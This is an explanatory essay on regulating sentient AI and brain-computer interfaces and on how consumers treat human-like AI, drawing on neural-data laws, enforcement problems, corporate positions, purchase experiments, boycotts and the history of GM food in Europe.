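In 2006, Wisconsin banned requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation. A California law in effect since 2008 bans requiring, coercing or compelling anyone to have an identification device implanted under the skin. About a dozen states now have similar laws, which still allow voluntary implants. Legislators had in mind employers who want to track staff and nursing homes that want to tag patients.

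More recent laws protect neural data, meaning information that a device records from the nervous system:

| Place | Protection | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | A constitutional amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it | 2021 |
| Colorado | Companies need consent to process neural data, but only if they use it, or intend to use it, to identify people | August 2024 |
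| California | Consumers can limit how companies use and share their neural data | January 2025 |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's constitutional amendment on brain data in 2023. It ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment and had bought one of the company's headsets, which read electrical activity in the brain. Colorado's law covers brain data only if it is used, or meant to be used, to identify someone. This leaves a large gap, because a company that wants to know whether an advertisement excites viewers may not need to know who they are.

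These laws are meant to make connecting brains to machines safer, on the assumption that people will do it. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, to begin trials in people. A law banning AI-enhanced humans, taken literally, could stop trials that aim to let paralyzed patients control a computer.

Louisiana in 2009 and Arizona in 2010 made it a crime to create certain human-animal hybrids, although nobody was close to producing the creatures that most people imagine. So the distance of the technology doesn't fully explain why there is no similar law on robot-human hybrids. Another reason may be that organized religious groups opposed creating human-animal embryos but don't oppose devices such as hearing aids.

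### Enforcing a ban without a test

A ban on sentient AI needs some way to tell which systems are sentient. Drunk-driving laws work because a breath test measures alcohol and scientists could check the test against blood samples. No comparable check exists for a test of AI sentience, because researchers would need some systems they already knew were sentient and others they knew were not.

Suppose they somehow had a test that was right 90% of the time for both kinds of system, and that 10 out of 1,000 advanced systems were sentient. The test would catch 9 of those 10. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 990, which is 99 systems. Of the 108 flagged systems, only 9 would be sentient:

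9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

A regulator who shut down everything the test flagged would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Someone who thinks machine suffering would be a catastrophe might accept that error rate, but a company facing closure would challenge the decision in court.

Regulators could ask experts how likely an AI system is to be sentient, and forbid any system with more than, say, a 10% chance. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2024 how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, the median answer was 1%, while the average was 12% because a minority gave high figures. Whether AI crossed the 10% line would depend on whether the regulator used the median or the average. The researchers were also unsure whether anyone could recognize subjective experience in a machine if it arose, and put the chance at 60%.

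British law on animals shows how a government can act when it is uncertain which beings are sentient. The United Kingdom's 2022 act lists the animals it covers, and the list can grow. Octopuses, crabs and lobsters were added to the vertebrates on it after a government-commissioned review found strong evidence that they are sentient, based on signs such as pain receptors and whether an injured animal tends its wounds. The country also set up an expert committee on animal sentience, which The Regulatory Review praises but wrongly describes as a substitute for legislating which species qualify.

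Much of that evidence would be worthless for a chatbot. Unlike a crab that guards an injured leg, a language model has learned from countless human descriptions of pain and may be imitating them. A system's internal structure might be better evidence. According to the Regulatory Review, Anthropic's researchers reported in April 2026 that they had found structures inside a model that represent emotions and influence its behavior. They cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

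That finding also complicates McClelland's proposal to ban AI with valenced states, which was meant to avoid the problem of consciousness. The ban might already cover a widely used product if these structures count as valenced states, and if they don't, someone has to explain what would count.

Companies would have good reasons not to investigate whether their AI is sentient. Fernandez and colleagues warn that developers may suppress evidence of consciousness to escape regulation. A law that punished only those who knowingly built sentient AI would make this worse, since a company that never investigated could truthfully say it did not know. Metzinger's moratorium would share this weakness. A better law might require developers to investigate and let outsiders inspect the results, without criminalizing an honest finding of possible sentience.

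In other areas, regulators get around such problems by measuring something simpler, such as using training compute to decide which models need attention. For sentience, they might ban particular designs, such as those with a global workspace. But they would first have to choose a theory of consciousness, and a developer could argue that they had chosen the wrong one.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

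Two leading AI companies have taken nearly opposite positions on whether their products might matter morally. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, that he sees no evidence that today's AI is conscious. He worries about "seemingly conscious AI", which would imitate consciousness so well that people would start campaigning for its rights. He wants companies to design AI that does not claim to have feelings, and has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

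On this view, the law should restrict the appearance of sentience instead of banning sentient AI. Such a rule would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot says it is lonely, just as Chinese officials can check whether an app offers virtual partners to children. It might also satisfy some survey respondents who support a ban, if what they dislike is the idea of a machine that seems human.

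The risk is that Suleyman is wrong about whether AI systems have feelings. If developers train a system never to mention feelings, its silence isn't evidence either way, and a system that suffered would look exactly like one that complied with the law. A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence, but researchers have so little evidence that losing them would matter.

Anthropic describes the moral status of its Claude models as "deeply uncertain". It began a research program on model welfare in 2025, and that August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have interests of their own.

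A company that holds this view can't promise to obey a ban on sentient AI, because it doesn't claim to know whether its AI is already sentient. If the law required proof of sentience, Anthropic could carry on as before. If it covered any system that might be sentient, Anthropic's statements could be used as evidence against it, while a competitor that had denied the possibility and done no research would have produced less evidence. A badly written ban could therefore punish a company for being more open about its uncertainty.

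Neither company is neutral. If a government decided that AI systems could suffer, Microsoft might have to change how it uses them. The Regulatory Review notes that critics also see uncertainty about consciousness as a corporate strategy for deflecting oversight, since a company might blame its software for harm. The Ohio bill's liability rules would block that argument even without its provisions on sentience.

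## What consumers buy, use and refuse

Even where no law forbids human-like AI or brain implants, consumers could keep such products off the market by refusing to pay for them. Surveys are weak evidence that they would, because agreeing to a ban in a survey is easier than going without a useful product every day.

### What people say and what they do

Psychologists call the difference between what people favor and what they do the attitude-behavior gap. The standard example is the "privacy paradox". *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) studied it among thousands of MIT students signing up for a digital wallet. Students who said they cared about privacy gave up private data, including their friends' email addresses, for an incentive as small as a free pizza. Shuffling the order in which students saw the wallets also changed which one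 they chose, often against their stated preferences, and giving them more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't help.

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, a 1977 review, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein found that attitudes predict behavior fairly well when both concern the same action toward the same thing. An opinion about a global ban on sentient AI concerns a law, while downloading a chatbot is a personal choice about a product that its maker doesn't advertise as sentient. The opinion should therefore predict the choice poorly, even among people who answered the pollster sincerely.

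People may want a rule even if they don't act that way without it, so their behavior isn't necessarily the better guide to what they want. Anthis and colleagues point out that many people vote for mandatory recycling although few recycled before the law required it. A person who abstains alone may achieve little, as with cage-free eggs, and may also end up worse off than their neighbors.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, put a price on this with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, then how much they would pay or need to be paid if all participating students on their campus had to deactivate too. Some students could later receive a real offer based on their answers, so it was in their interest to answer honestly. These are the averages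 for current users:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user, with others also asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sales and download figures reflect only the first row, where TikTok looks like a product its users value highly. Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. The finding is less clear than the dollar averages suggest, since 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

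Generative AI might be a similar trap. A student may use a chatbot mainly because classmates do, and be happy to see it disappear for everyone. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI if they could, rising to 55% of those aged 18 to 24. But this result doesn't distinguish people who feel trapped into using AI from people who never use it. Researchers could test whether users feel trapped by repeating the TikTok experiment with chatbots.

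The argument is weaker for AI companions, because someone without a virtual girlfriend loses little when a neighbor gets one. It would be very strong for brain implants that made people faster at their jobs. A worker could dread the operation, have it anyway to keep up with colleagues, and sincerely support a ban throughout.

### Unease at machines that seem to feel

Laboratory experiments suggest that human-likeness itself may put buyers off. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost human and suddenly become unnerving. He called this dip in liking the "uncanny valley".

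Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that human-like machines make people uneasy because they seem able to feel. They gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer and asked how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The average rating was 1.22 for an ordinary but powerful computer, 1.36 for one that could plan and act independently, and 3.27 for one that could feel hunger, fear and other emotions.

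In another of their experiments, about 120 people watched a 12-second film of a robot called Kaspar. Those who saw its human-like face were more uneasy (1.77) than those who saw only the wiring at its back (1.32), and they thought it more capable of feeling pain and fear. Gray and Wegner also found that a man described as unable to feel anything was more unnerving than an ordinary man. People seem to be disturbed when something they expect to have feelings lacks them, or when something they expect to lack feelings has them.

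The supercomputer result comes from only about 15 people per description, most of them young and all recruited in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The robot was real, and even its face raised ratings only slightly above the bottom of the scale. The supercomputer result also differs from the experiments with Corion, the fictional assistant, in which autonomy raised perceived harm more consistently than sentience did. But unease and perceived harm are different reactions, and a machine that gets hungry may seem creepy without seeming dangerous.

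In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017), 92 people watched two characters have an emotional conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same scene, but those who believed that autonomous AI was producing it found it eerier. In more recent experiments, however, reported in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, Ratajczyk found that appearance was the main influence on eeriness, while the match between a character's appearance and its supposed mind affected how likable it was. If that is right, companies can avoid much of the eeriness by leaving out the face, as most chatbot makers do.

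None of these experiments asked anyone to buy anything. Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, came closer by showing 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people a picture of one of three home robots and asking how interested they would be in purchasing it, from 0 to 10:

| Robot | Human-likeness of its looks, out of 100 | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
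| Jibo | 1 | 5.44 | 4.67 |
| Kuri | 23 | 5.76 | 5.00 |
| Nadine | 97 | 3.06 | 4.08 |

Americans were much less interested in Nadine, which has human-like skin and hair. The smaller drop among Japanese participants could be due to chance. The study used only one robot for each level of human likeness, so some people may have disliked Nadine in particular. A second study largely addresses that objection by showing two groups the same photograph of the woman Nadine is modeled on. Americans' comfort averaged 8.35 when the caption called her a human and 4.61 when it called her a robot.

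In Castelo and Sarvary's third study, about 200 people each in the United States and Japan read about Pepper, a customer service robot described as either able or unable to understand and express emotions. Emotional abilities lowered Americans' comfort with the robot from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised Japanese participants' comfort from 5.02 to 5.64, although the Japanese result is borderline. Castelo and Sarvary suggest that Americans draw a sharper line between people and things, partly for religious reasons. Japanese participants were much more willing to say that robots have souls. If culture explains the difference, Americans' dislike of human-like machines is probably not fixed by human psychology, and it may weaken as people get used to them.

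Average opinion is also a poor guide to whether a product will sell. A companion robot that 90% of Americans find repellent could still be very profitable if the other 10% bought one. And few people seem to consider human-likeness a problem unless they are asked about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) counted the qualities that respondents requested or rejected, and only 5% rejected human-likeness, compared with 18% who objected to AI that was biased or influenced their opinions.

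### Labels that mention AI

Consumers react badly to the word "AI" even when the product isn't human-like. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments with more than 1,000 US adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that read the term was less likely to say it would buy the television. The researchers found the same effect in eight product categories, and a stronger one for products that people are nervous about buying, such as medical devices. Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that "AI" also did worse than "high tech" every time.

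Parks Associates' *Consumer AI Misses the Mark* reports that advertising a product as including AI lowers people's stated likelihood of buying it, and that this effect had grown since 2024 even as more people used generative AI. But these responses measure attitudes, and the results of studies of actual transactions vary widely.

The largest effect comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The product was the same, so customers were refusing the seller. The experiment took place three years before ChatGPT, when few of them could have had a good conversation with a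 machine.

In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI projects with other projects before and after the change, and estimated that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Together these figures imply that the remaining backers also gave less each:

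(1 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.239) ≈ 0.79

The average pledge to AI projects fell by roughly a fifth. This estimate assumes that they would otherwise have followed the same trend as other projects, which is questionable in a year when public concern about AI jumped. Even so, pledges fell most for projects whose creators disclosed the most AI use.

Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments suggest that backers were mainly judging quality. People thought creators were less competent when AI did more of the work, but a detailed, believable disclosure reduced the damage. If people had objected to AI on principle, how well the creator explained using it shouldn't have mattered.

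An AI label can even reduce sales because people trust it. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a nine-month experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-shopping site, some of whom saw a summary of customer reviews. When the summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, the researchers' estimates imply that labeling it "AI-Generated" raised dealer appointments by about a fifth and cut purchases by about half. These changes are relative to the about 2.6% of visits to a car's page that led to an appointment and the 0.1% that led to a purchase.

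Choi and colleagues argue that shoppers believed the AI had read every review, so they took the listed weaknesses more seriously before spending about $62,000. Consistent with this, the label made no clear difference to purchases when the summary listed only strengths. However, the estimate depends on a small number of sales.

The most recent experiment, in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found no clear evidence that consumers value a product less when they know an AI designed it. People designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others with no human input. Consumers tried a game and stated what they would pay to keep playing it, with real money at stake. Those who didn't know who had designed a game were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, compared with 6.0 cents more among those who did know, a difference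 that could easily be chance. The first group hadn't guessed which games were the AI's, because they rated both kinds equally likely to be a person's work.

The "human" games also contained AI-written code, so the experiment can't show how consumers would treat a game made without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's consumers had played the game before they named a price, whereas Kickstarter backers pay for something that may not exist yet. This difference probably matters, because people seem to treat "AI" as a warning about quality when they can't check the quality themselves, and to largely ignore the label when they can. Companies that sell human-like AI can let people check by offering free trials.

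Some people object to AI use itself, not just to poor quality. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up some of their own resources to punish people who had used a language model. But Roddel (2025), in *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online*, reports that people buying diarrhea medicine or acne cream would rather deal with a chatbot, presumably to avoid being judged. Those customers might avoid a chatbot that seemed more human.

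### Worried users

Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. A quarter use them daily, and 4% use them almost constantly. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one, according to a summary by the AI news site AInauten.

Young adults are the clearest example of people using a technology they distrust. Among those aged 18 to 29, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected harm to society. The same people answered both questions, so at least 14% (66 + 48 − 100) used chatbots and expected harm. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 32%.

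Non-users in the Annenberg survey were more pessimistic about AI than heavy users. Some non-users may be refusing on principle, but others may just have no need for a chatbot, and using one may also make people think better of it. Still, a third of heavy users expected harm from AI.

Figures on AI companions are more relevant here than figures on general chatbot use. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It defined AI companions as digital friends or characters designed for conversations that feel personal. It found that 72% of the teenagers had used one and 52% did so regularly. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done. Human-likeness evidently doesn't put most teenagers off trying companions, although many adults would presumably answer differently.

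### Boycotts and a bankruptcy

Organized refusals have so far had small or brief effects. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users threatened to quit. Duolingo reported 40% more daily users that spring than a year earlier, though growth had slowed from 49% in the previous quarter. Von Ahn told investors that the backlash was one reason growth came in at the low end of the company's forecast.

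A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT in early 2026, at first because OpenAI's president had donated to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew when OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. TechCrunch reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a single day. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even four times as many could be a tiny share of users. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose at the same time, which suggests that many protesters switched to another chatbot. ChatGPT has since become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by TechSpot.

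People were protesting lost jobs in one case and a company's politics in the other, not machines that seem human. A boycott works best when customers can punish one firm by moving to another, but someone who objects to all human-like AI would have to give up chatbots altogether.

Investors once valued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, at over $1 billion. Futurism reported its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in December the company announced that a buyer had bid a little over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of that valuation. The company's failure at first looks like consumers rejecting human-like AI.

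Other causes explain Character.AI's bankruptcy better than consumer rejection does. Its founders had left for Google in 2024. Families had sued over the deaths of young users, and in November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which drove away some of its keenest users. Most people used the service for free, while the company paid for the computing power behind every reply, and general chatbots had become good at playing characters too. A fall in adult use before the lawsuits would be evidence of rejection, but the bankruptcy alone is not. Character.AI says that the service will continue, which suggests that some people still want it.

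### Brain implants for patients and for everyone else

Public opinion of technology inside the body depends heavily on its purpose. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately (*AI and Human Enhancement*, 2022). Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. But 77% favored such implants to help paralyzed people move.

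One in five said they would want the enhancement chip for themselves. That is about 50 million American adults, far more than any manufacturer would need. Pew also found that 59% would consider the chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if they became widespread, which is how a product market trap would begin.

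A German experiment separated medical use from enhancement more carefully. In *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (2022), Sebastian Sattler and Dana Pietralla described a device connecting the brain to a computer to 1,089 adults, and randomly varied whether it treated a condition or enhanced a healthy person, and whether it required surgery. People were more willing to use the device for treatment, and when it didn't require surgery. Part of the resistance to implants is therefore probably resistance to surgery, and could fade if engineers found a less invasive method.

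Patients' behavior matches the favorable answers in these surveys. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which electrically stimulate the hearing nerve, and Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people with severe paralysis had its brain implant. Healthy people cannot yet buy an implant that makes them think faster, so there are no purchases to compare with what they say about enhancement. If such a product comes, it may well come through medicine, as cosmetic surgery did, after years of use in patients have shown that the operation is safe.

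### Genetically modified food in Europe

Consumer dislike has occasionally kept a technology out of shops. The best-known case is genetically modified (GM) food in Europe, although an early GM product sold well there. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, started selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them.

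In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in an experiment. Other scientists disputed the work, but newspapers and campaigners took up the cause, and within about a year the big British supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. European rules that took effect in 2004 required a label on food when more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. Most food manufacturers changed their ingredients to avoid the label.

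Shoppers were less united against GM food than its absence from shelves suggested. Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux tested French consumers with real money in *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004) and found that 35% would not buy GM food at any price, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% did not mind it. In a free market, the last two groups would have kept a cheap GM product on sale. Retailers took that option away because they feared losing the 35% and because replacing the ingredient cost little.

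Labels also affected what people bought. European rules don't require labels on meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for its livestock, so Europeans who would refuse a GM tomato eat these products every day.

AI meets some of the conditions that turned dislike into exclusion:

| Condition for GM food in Europe | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|
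| A label told shoppers what they were buying | Partly. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 and the EU's AI Act contains similar duties, but no label could yet say whether a system is sentient |
| A nearly identical alternative cost about the same | For pictures, stories and games, often. For a chatbot that answers at midnight, hardly |
| Farmers gained more from the technology than shoppers did | Mostly not, since chatbots help the people who use them |
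| A few retailers could remove it at little cost | Partly. Apple and Google control the main app stores, but both also offer AI products |

The comparison with supermarkets is weakest for app stores. A supermarket that dropped GM tomatoes lost a few pence per can, while Google would be acting against its own product, Gemini, if it dropped AI apps from its store. Kickstarter, which has less at stake, chose to require disclosure of AI use and let backers decide.

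The AI product most like genetically modified food is probably the talking toy. Parents can read the box and buy an ordinary teddy bear instead, and toy shops have reputations to protect and no AI business of their own. One frightening news story about a child could have the same effect as Pusztai's claims about genetically modified potatoes. Surgeons could also refuse to fit enhancement implants. But much of the AI that people meet is more like the genetically modified soy in animal feed, because it comes inside a search engine or customer service line they would use anyway.
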